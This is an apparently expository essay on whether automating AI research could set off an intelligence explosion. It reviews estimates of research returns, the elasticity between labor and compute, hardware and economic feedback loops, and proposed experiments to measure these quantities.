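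Research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth to get a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, giving half the weight to a study of how fast the price of running AI systems fell for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Efficiency has therefore grown only slightly faster than research staff, and the efficiency returns are 1.07.

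The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of them. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that an AI system succeeds at 50% of the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.

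Tadepalli converts time horizons into a share of work by looking at how working hours are spread over short and long tasks in METR's test suite. The fitted curve implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

Since every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges:

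| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Research explodes in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for σ and for the spread of task lengths extend further down than up. More robustly, efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, so the supply of AI labor is more likely to be the constraint than the tasks left to people.

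The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, hardly matters in this exercise because it enters only the capability condition, which usually holds by a wide margin. Learning its exact value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether research explodes, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. With the other inputs at their baselines, lowering σ from 0.61 to zero reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35, which still meets the condition.

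That margin may be too large. The curve for task lengths relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4, or to 0.5 if σ is also zero. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. The method ranks tasks by length alone, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to automate.

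A rough comparison with practice also gives a lower figure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The remaining share therefore fell by about a quarter in five months, a rate of about 50% a year, compared with about 92% in Tadepalli's baseline. Substituting Anthropic's rate would lower the capability returns to just under 1 and make σ matter much more. However, five months is a short period, and completing work with little supervision is a stricter test than succeeding half the time.

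The efficiency estimate is no more secure. One of its four sources counts only improvements that help at every scale of training, and these made training just 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This source alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1. Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to prevent an explosion should limit efficiency, and calculates that a 6% cut in the efficiency returns would be enough at the baseline. The interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the 6% mainly reflects how close the baseline is to the threshold.

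The model leaves out compute for experiments and training. Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and presents the model as an account of AI labor only. Even if both conditions held and AI labor grew explosively, a fixed supply of experiments could keep research below a ceiling. The 2% therefore applies only to substitution between tasks and does not rule out a compute bottleneck.

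The model also leaves out full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at that one task. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, better judgment raises the value of all the other research inputs.

### Letting hardware and output grow as well

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. Over several years, AI could also improve chip design, and a richer economy could buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field raises research productivity in others.

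Automation activates two feedback loops in this network. In the technological loop, better software and hardware provide more AI labor, which improves software and hardware further. In the economic loop, new technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for research in the rest of the economy. With λ at 1, a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves software by 1%, hardware by 5% and general technology by 0.32%. They find that growth explodes once AI does 13% of tasks everywhere, 17% of software and hardware research, or 20% of hardware research alone.

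A simplified calculation shows where these thresholds come from. Suppose that tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, that AI does a share f of them, and that the number of human researchers is constant. An extra 1% of AI labor then raises research effort by f percent. If AI works only in hardware research, this eventually improves hardware by 5f percent, so the same spending on chips supports 5f percent more AI labor. If 5f exceeds 1, this increase is larger than the first and the loop accelerates, so the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If AI also does a share f of software research, better software adds another f percent. The total is then 6f percent, and the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%.

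When automation extends across the whole economy, the calculation has to include output. Suppose physical capital earns a third of income and grows in proportion to output, and AI also does a share f of the work of producing goods. The extra 1% of AI labor then raises output by f percent directly and by about 0.48f percent through better general technology. If spending on chips rises in line with output, AI labor grows by a further 1.48f percent.

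| Where AI does a share f of the work | Eventual rise in AI labor from an extra 1% | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5f% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f% | 17% |
| Everywhere | about 7.5f% | 13% |

Hardware contributes most of the total, so the thresholds depend heavily on its β of 0.2. If hardware's β were 0.5, perhaps because chips were approaching physical limits, the thresholds would rise to 50%, 33% and 22%. Software research alone would be on the borderline even if AI did all of it, because its β is about 1.

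A little automation elsewhere can therefore be decisive. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In the simplified calculation, software contributes 1%, hardware 0.25% and output about 0.07%, for a total of 1.32%. The economic loop is the weakest of these channels and probably among the slowest, since it works through new factories and new chips. Chan and colleagues point out that better software can be used almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. So meeting the 20% threshold for hardware would not by itself make an explosion fast.

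A threshold of 13% seems low next to Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already do 81% of tasks in US private business, without explosive growth. But the threshold refers to AI labor, which grows with every advance in software and chips, whereas most existing machines improve much more slowly. The threshold also depends on the Cobb–Douglas assumption, under which AI labor can always make up for a shortage of human labor. If tasks are complements, automating a fixed share below 100% is never enough for explosive growth, because the remaining human tasks eventually limit output.

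Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Their reasoning resembles Tadepalli's second condition. At σ = 0.5, people stop being the constraint if the share of tasks they must do falls by more than 29% each time research effort needs to double. At σ = 0.3, the share must fall by more than 38%. The speed at which the remaining human tasks disappear therefore matters more than the share already automated on a given date.

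By that measure, automation has been much faster in AI research than in the economy that Jones and Tonetti studied. They estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. Anthropic's figures imply about 50% a year, so the slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations is a poor guide to what happens inside an AI company.

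The last tasks may still be much harder to automate than the first. Chan and colleagues accept that fast automation could in principle trigger an explosion despite bottlenecks, but note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Some steps may also take a long time no matter who does them, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

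## How far labor can replace compute in AI research

If better algorithms lower the cost of AI labor faster than the cost of experiments, an intelligence explosion may depend on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is above or below 1. The main estimate for AI research infers σ from how much labor and compute companies bought as prices changed. It is either far above 1 or close to 0, depending on how one counts compute. Nobody has yet measured σ by giving research teams different amounts of staff and compute.

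### Inferring σ from what companies buy

A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost hires staff and rents chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If wages then rise relative to the price of compute, the company shifts towards chips, and the size of the shift reveals σ. With a CES function, the cheapest mix satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant,

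where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to compute, compute per employee quadruples when σ is 2, but rises by only 41% when σ is 0.5. Spending on compute grows relative to spending on staff in the first case and shrinks in the second.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. It compares each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the result. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The other wages come mostly from job postings and salary websites. Compute prices are the rental rates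 of the chips each company probably used.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input is total research compute, and at −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when it is the number of near-frontier experiments. Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42, which gives 95% ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The second range just reaches the value for manufacturing, 0.7. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the data cover only four companies.

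A negative σ is impossible in the model. It would mean a cost-minimizing company buys less compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to staff. Whitfill and Wu therefore treat the estimate of −0.10 as zero and attribute the difference to noise. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

Suppose that over several years the price of compute falls by 90%, a company's wages and staff numbers stay the same, and its largest training run and research compute both grow 100-fold.

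If the input is compute, labor has become ten times as expensive relative to it, and compute per employee has risen 100-fold. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2. If the input is frontier-sized experiments, each one now takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee, because compute per employee has also risen 100-fold. The tenfold price rise has not changed this ratio, so σ is 0.

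The company spends ten times as much on research compute in both versions. This suggests that compute and labor are substitutes in the first version, where compute has become cheaper, and complements in the second, where it has become more expensive.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they estimated each company's training compute from its published models and assumed research compute was always a third of that. The ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Whitfill and Wu call this a significant limitation and warn that the frontier estimate in particular "could be badly wrong", because a fixed ratio means the number of frontier experiments never changes.

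The second estimate, −0.10, comes from the frontier version, which controls for training compute. Research compute then cannot vary independently, so relative prices can explain only differences in headcount. The estimate therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, a 10% higher relative wage went with about 1% more staff. It does not separately measure the number of experiments.

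The fixed ratio also weakens an argument for preferring the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the compute version were correct, adding training compute as a control should leave the estimate of σ unchanged, but it changes the estimate drastically. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding the control would probably change the estimate even if that version were correct.

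### How companies spend their research compute

Later figures suggest that a 1:3 ratio of research to training compute is far too low. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on "training" compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for "research" compute, an expense it spread over several years. Epoch AI did not know how OpenAI separated the two, so it combined them. It assumed that the research expense was spread over two years and estimated a total of $5 billion, of which final training runs took about a tenth. If everything else counts as research, the ratio is 9:1.

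That error would be harmless if it were the same every year, because multiplying all the research compute figures by 27 changes the constant in the equation but not σ. A critic calculated that, by Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's recent research compute would have cost about $30 million, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion. That gap would also leave σ unchanged if it were proportionally the same every year.

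A trend in the ratio would substantially change both estimates of σ. In the example above, suppose that research compute had grown only tenfold while the largest training run grew 100-fold. Compute per employee would then have risen tenfold as compute became ten times cheaper, giving a σ of 1. The number of frontier experiments would have fallen to a tenth as their price rose tenfold, also giving a σ of 1. If research compute had instead grown 1,000-fold, the two estimates would be 3 and −1. The assumption of a fixed ratio may therefore explain part of the gap between 2.58 and −0.10.

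Davidson's impression is that companies have expanded their largest training runs faster than their total compute, which would bring both estimates closer to 1. Public data cannot confirm this because they include no yearly series for any of the four companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare only OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, at roughly one point in time. They add that equal spending does not mean equal computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do.

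### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| | Research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
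| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The estimate from 2020 onwards covers the period most like the present, but it is too imprecise to show whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. If researchers become better at using compute, both their wages and their compute may rise, even if neither increase causes the other. For the row on local wages, Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of wage differences predicted by local pay for skilled workers, and the results changed little.

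They describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. This estimate matches a correction that Whitfill made after Davidson objected that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and lowered the price of compute accordingly. With this adjustment, companies appear to have responded to a much larger fall in price, so the estimate of σ drops.

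This correction seems incomplete. An algorithm that lets each chip run twice as many experiments halves the effective price of compute and doubles its effective quantity, but Whitfill's equation changes only the price. Suppose algorithms also improve 100-fold in the original example. The effective price has then fallen 1,000-fold, and adjusting only for that gives a σ of 0.67. Also adjusting the quantity, which has risen 10,000-fold, gives 1.33. With steady trends, the full correction moves σ towards 1 but never past it, because better algorithms do not change what companies spent. The figure of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that compute and labor are complements. If algorithms improve experiments and labor equally, σ does not affect whether research explodes, so the figure is also less important than it looks.

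All these estimates assume that companies pay market prices and choose the cheapest mix of labor and compute for research. But a company may get its chips through an investment deal, pay its staff largely in shares that have risen sharply in value, or buy compute now because it expects to automate research later. Whitfill accepted that such costs could bias σ, especially if they changed over time.

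### Whether values from manufacturing apply

Without a reliable estimate of σ for AI research, sceptics can use estimates from manufacturing instead. Davidson, in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, treats these estimates as weak evidence and expects σ to be higher in AI research.

Most estimates of substitution between inputs measure how output responds within a year or so. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of years. A sceptic can answer that new research methods also need testing, which takes compute. Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates from manufacturing already include some changes of method.

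Davidson also gives an extreme example in which unlimited AI researchers could, in principle, fully replace compute for experiments by doing the calculations in their heads. But AI researchers also run on chips, and they would use far more chips than the experiments would.

Extrapolation is a more serious problem. According to Davidson, studies usually observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. With a weight of one half on compute, doubling labor raises research effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.71. That difference would be too small to detect in most datasets. With a million times as much labor, research effort rises 1,000-fold and 5.6-fold, respectively. The true curve could also flatten sooner than a CES function fitted to small changes, so this uncertainty does not favor either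 side.

The estimates from manufacturing also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times. That slightly exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 that ρ = −0.4 implies for unlimited labor, and it requires no superhuman ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and better researchers might still compete for the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu's headcounts don't measure researchers' ability, so they can't settle the question either.

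Davidson's last argument is that AI can improve in many ways, some of which need few large experiments. Researchers might collect better data, build better tools around existing models or learn more from small trials, and would choose whichever route needed the least compute. This works if the routes are alternatives, but if they are all necessary, the slowest one eventually limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which total compute use is the sum of what two necessary processes use. If both start out using the same amount and AI cuts one to zero, overall efficiency only doubles.

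Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This range relies heavily on his judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited labor could speed up progress at least 10-fold and probably more than 30-fold. Sceptics who find a lower maximum speed-up plausible have little reason to accept the range.

### What past growth in compute and labor implies

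In the discussion of Davidson's note, a critic argued that history rules out a low σ. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the current era of AI, compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers at the frontier has grown by three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, one should have become a hard limit on progress.

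Suppose that 1% more labor and 1% more compute would raise research effort equally today, and that the ratio of compute to labor has grown 100,000-fold since 2012. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labor in 2012 would have raised research effort by only 0.01%. Hiring more researchers would have achieved almost nothing because there were too few chips, which the critic found hard to believe. At ρ = −0.2, the figure is 0.09%, which is still low.

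A low σ also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. That share doesn't appear to have shrunk recently. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two- to threefold a year at leading companies. The comparison is rough because the compute figures include chips used to serve customers and the staff figures leave out rising pay.

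Davidson found the historical argument fairly compelling against a CES function of raw compute and labor, but much weaker if the function uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. That number has probably stayed similar or fallen somewhat, because training runs have grown so much. He guesses that labor, adjusted for duplication and declining average quality, has grown perhaps tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labor relative to experiments lowers the gain in output from 1% more labor from about 0.7% to 0.5%. Experiments would have become scarcer relative to labor, but not a hard limit. Companies would also have had to spend much more on compute to run the same number of experiments.

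Yet Davidson's own note cites the same history as evidence against the frontier version. Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, progress should have slowed as their number fell. The argument is strong against a σ near zero but weaker against 0.7, because additional researchers could have made up for some of the lost experiments. It also applies to the world as a whole, and an individual company could have maintained its number of experiments by spending more.

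The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but whose staff think at a tenth of the speed and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company might progress ten times more slowly, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better staff ended at exactly OpenAI's present level. Davidson considered this probably the best argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one. A CES function allows some asymmetry between losing and gaining labor. At ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labor makes research about four times slower, while ten times the labor makes it 2.4 times faster. Sceptics can also point out that researchers already ask for more compute, which the slow company's staff would have less reason to do.

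### Evidence from 2026

More recent work has clarified what to measure but has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings on σ inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

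For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably limit progress. That is compatible with a ceiling of 5 or of 100, so it doesn't give a value for σ.

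Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The last answer would help separate duplicated work from substitution, because doubling both inputs should double research effort. The other two answers would reveal little about σ, since managers would have to distinguish a 38% gain from a 41% gain. Asking about a hundredfold increase in labor would distinguish values of σ better, although no manager has experienced one.

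Current budgets do not show the value of σ either, because σ depends on how the split between compute and labor changes when prices change. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on R&D compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, compared with $2.9 billion for staff and other expenses. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai about 2.5 times as much. These figures help to estimate the present weight on compute.

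AI labor may eventually provide better data on how far labor can replace compute, because it competes with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. As algorithms make AI labor cheaper, a company would shift compute towards it if σ were above 1 and towards experiments if σ were below 1. The recent jump probably happened because AI systems became useful for the first time, not because they became cheaper. Once they are established throughout research, changes in the split could be much more informative.

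An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly assigning labor and compute to research teams. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomizing compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labor as a cheaper stand-in for human staff. Several recent test environments contain parts of such an experiment:

- *RSIGym* (2026) lets an experimenter vary an AI agent's total budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them while keeping the rest of the setup fixed.
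- *TasteVal* (2026) gives AI systems and human experts 40 hours on a single GPU and tests how well they choose experiments, while a separate coding agent carries them out. This could show how much better judgment can get out of the same compute.
- *AutoScientists* (2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent at equal experimental compute. The teams do more thinking, but they also organize their work differently, so the comparison does not isolate the amount of labor.
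- *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, for the same agent and model, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. The cause could run the other way, since an agent whose search is going well may simply continue.

*AutoScientists* also shows labor limiting the use of compute. Each experiment ran only 1.52 times as fast on two GPUs as on one, and 2.18 times as fast on four, because the AI systems' thinking took as long as before. These figures imply that roughly 30% of the original time did not depend on the number of GPUs. Even unlimited GPUs would speed up each experiment only three- to fourfold unless the AI systems also thought faster.

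A full experiment would vary labor and compute independently, each over at least a hundredfold range. Even that would probably use small models, so it would not test the sceptics' claim that the important discoveries need experiments near the frontier. A company could include experiments at that scale, but each would use compute that could otherwise go to its next model.

### What a precise value would settle

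A σ clearly above 1 would refute the compute bottleneck argument. With a σ of 0.7 and a weight of one half on compute, the initial speed-up would be at most about fivefold, so forecasters could rule out many scenarios in which progress becomes a hundred times faster as soon as AI systems take over.

Companies would still not know whether progress would accelerate afterwards. With φ = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, an explosion requires the efficiency of experiments to grow faster than A^0.6, whether σ is 0.2 or 0.9. To find out whether it grows that fast, companies would have to track how the compute needed to test a new idea changes as their algorithms improve. They would also still not know the value of φ.

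## How strongly past ideas speed up new ones

Economists cannot observe φ directly, so they study how earlier discoveries affect later ones by comparing a field's research effort with its progress over time. They can seldom determine φ itself from these records, but they can get a fair estimate of the returns to research, λ/β. When labor is the only input, fully automated research can accelerate only if λ/β exceeds 1.

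Published estimates for software mostly fall between 0.8 and 4, with wide margins of error. They drop below 1 once forecasters account for only labor, not compute, growing in a software intelligence explosion. A newer approach estimates how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next, without choosing a production function. In September 2026, this approach put the feedback at a little over half the strength needed for acceleration, but several of the inputs were guesses.

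### Dividing one growth rate by another

Let R be research effort, g_R its growth rate and g_A the growth rate of the stock of ideas. The law of motion gives

g_A = θ·A^(−β)·R^λ.

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

(1/g_A)·dg_A/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A.

If progress is steady, g_A does not change, so the left side is zero and

λ/β = g_A/g_R.

For example, if effort grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, the returns are 1.5. The method needs only two growth rates, so it is popular in fields with little data.

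The assumption of steady growth has some basis, because growth tends toward a steady rate. If ideas grow too fast for the rate at which effort is growing, the right side of the second equation is negative, and progress slows until the two are in balance. But this can take many years. Until then, the ratio g_A/g_R overstates the returns if progress is slowing and understates them if it is speeding up. For example, if effort stays constant, ideas still accumulate for a while at a falling rate, but g_R is zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true returns are.

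Data on steady growth also can't determine λ and β separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits the data exactly as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. Both pairs imply acceleration under full automation, but each doubling would take 29% less time than the one before with the first pair, and 16% less with the second.

### The record outside AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that they are. It compared research effort with progress in the US economy as a whole and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and found that steady progress had required more and more researchers.

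*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines the data for the whole US economy. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues calculated the ratio slightly differently and got 0.32, which means a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. With that β, keeping productivity growing at the same rate takes almost nine times as much research effort each time productivity doubles.

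Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of college-educated men, a method that is open to criticism. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a law of motion with random shocks to the same figures, they got returns of about 0.25, but they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent observations would.

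The evidence for low returns depends partly on assuming that research has a substantial effect on productivity, and on having counted the right researchers. Few people believe that research has no effect on productivity.

### Estimates for chess and other software

Better data exist for one piece of software, the open-source chess program Stockfish, which has a public record of its playing strength and of the tests its developers run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains in strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency and used the number of tests per day as a measure of research effort. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives returns of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible.

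The growth ratio would have greatly overstated returns for Stockfish. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, which is nearly three times the fitted value of 0.83. If the fitted value is right, 23% growth in testing would support only about 19% growth in efficiency in the long run, so Stockfish was still far from steady growth.

Returns of 0.83 also imply a mild slowdown. If AI researchers improved software under the same λ and β, and their number grew in proportion to the software's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would take 6% longer than the last. After a thousandfold improvement, doublings would take about 1.8 times as long as at the start. However, tests are closer to experiments than to labor, so the estimate does not measure what more programmers would have achieved with the same number of tests.

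For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one data point each, an average rate of progress. They measured research effort by how many people published papers in each field, and used the data point to update a very broad prior distribution, whose 90% interval for the returns ran from 0.03 to 37.5. SAT solvers are programs that look for values to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints.

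| Field | Returns to research | 90% interval | Simple growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, and the solvers' rate of progress is a rough inference from a finding that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. The other estimates are fairly close to the simple growth ratio, and a single data point is not enough to tell whether that ratio is as misleading as it was for chess.

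Ho and Whitfill used the same statistical method for AI, measuring research effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges were wide and overlapped, though the 90% interval for language models lay above 1. Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 for AI software. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 for the efficiency of AI labor also came from dividing growth rates.

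Much of the disagreement comes from deciding whose work counts. Language models use residual connections, a design borrowed largely from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. Counting only the leading companies leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that broader measures would probably show slower growth in effort, and therefore higher returns. But many of the added papers would be unrelated to language models, and discoveries made outside the companies may not work at the scale of their largest models.

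### What changes when compute counts as an input

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. In logarithms, these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, effort grew at

(2/3)·1.3 + (1/3)·0.85 = 1.15,

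and the returns are 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. With staff as the only input, the same data would give 1.3. Part of the progress that one might credit to researchers came from giving them more chips.

Compute matters a second time in the forecast. Past effort grew because companies added both staff and chips, but in a software intelligence explosion only labor grows. In a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of two-thirds on compute, doubling labor raises effort by just 26%, because effort depends on the cube root of labor. The returns to labor alone are therefore a third of the returns to effort:

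| Source of the estimate | Returns to all effort | Returns to labor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Computer-vision papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All three fall below 1, so research would speed up when AI took over and then gradually slow down. This result already holds at σ = 1, so it does not depend on complementarity. If σ is below 1, the feedback weakens further as labor outgrows experiments.

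Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed per experiment, as Davidson argued, but this does not undo the threefold cut for the OpenAI estimate. That estimate is based on the number of chips rather than experiments. Any resulting increase in experiments per chip therefore already appears as faster progress and higher measured returns, and adding it separately would count it twice.

For the estimates based on counts of papers, whether being able to run more experiments offsets the cut depends on what the counts measure. It does if they measure all effective effort, including the extra experiments. In that case, research on language models would accelerate if the number of possible experiments grew faster than about A^0.3, and research on computer vision would accelerate if it grew faster than about A^0.7. If the counts measure only people and chips, the cut remains.

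### How fast software has improved

These estimates could also be too low because they assume that AI software improves about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year in February 2026, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The tenfold figure includes post-training, the stage in which companies teach a trained model to reason and follow instructions, which earlier studies mostly missed.

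With OpenAI's inputs unchanged, tenfold software progress raises the returns from 0.96 to 2.0, and progress of 2-fold to 50-fold gives returns of 0.6 to 3.4. Dividing by three to account for fixed compute lowers the central value to 0.67 and the range to 0.2 to 1.1. On this method, faster software progress therefore makes acceleration possible, but only near the top of the range.

It is hard to be more precise because there is so little data. Researchers often pick a level of performance and track how much training compute the most efficient model needs to reach it. Each trend may rest on only a few models, and some imply absurdly fast growth in efficiency, such as 30,000-fold a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, usually assuming that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the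 true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one such study found.

Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. One data technique is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train.

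If companies count the student model's efficiency as software progress, they should also count the teacher model's training and the purchased data as inputs. Measured effort would then grow faster, and the estimated returns to it would be lower. Some of the measured progress may also come from algorithms that help more in larger training runs, which would further weaken the case for the same gains on fixed compute.

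### Experiments that could improve the estimates

Because the historical data are so poor, Ho and Whitfill argue that forecasters would now learn more from controlled experiments than from further statistical work. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Earlier work on that second question analyzed published results, so it could not control which algorithms or data each model used. If most progress comes from data, they would lower their probability of an explosion, though AI systems might also learn to produce and filter data.

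They also want to know how well discoveries from small training runs carry over to large ones, but testing this at the frontier requires a run that few organizations can afford.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, is more pessimistic about experiments in the next year or two, because they would use AI systems that probably cannot automate all of AI research. Those systems would run into diminishing returns even if a later, fully capable system would not, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence about an explosion. This is a serious problem for tests that use AI agents as the labor. It matters less for experiments on data or on whether results from small runs carry over to large ones, since human researchers can run those.

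### Measuring the loop without a production function

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid choosing a function. They doubt that anyone yet understands how people, AI systems and experiments combine in research, partly because AI systems become more capable as well as more numerous. But to tell whether progress is accelerating today, one only needs to know how strongly each quantity responds to a small change in the others.

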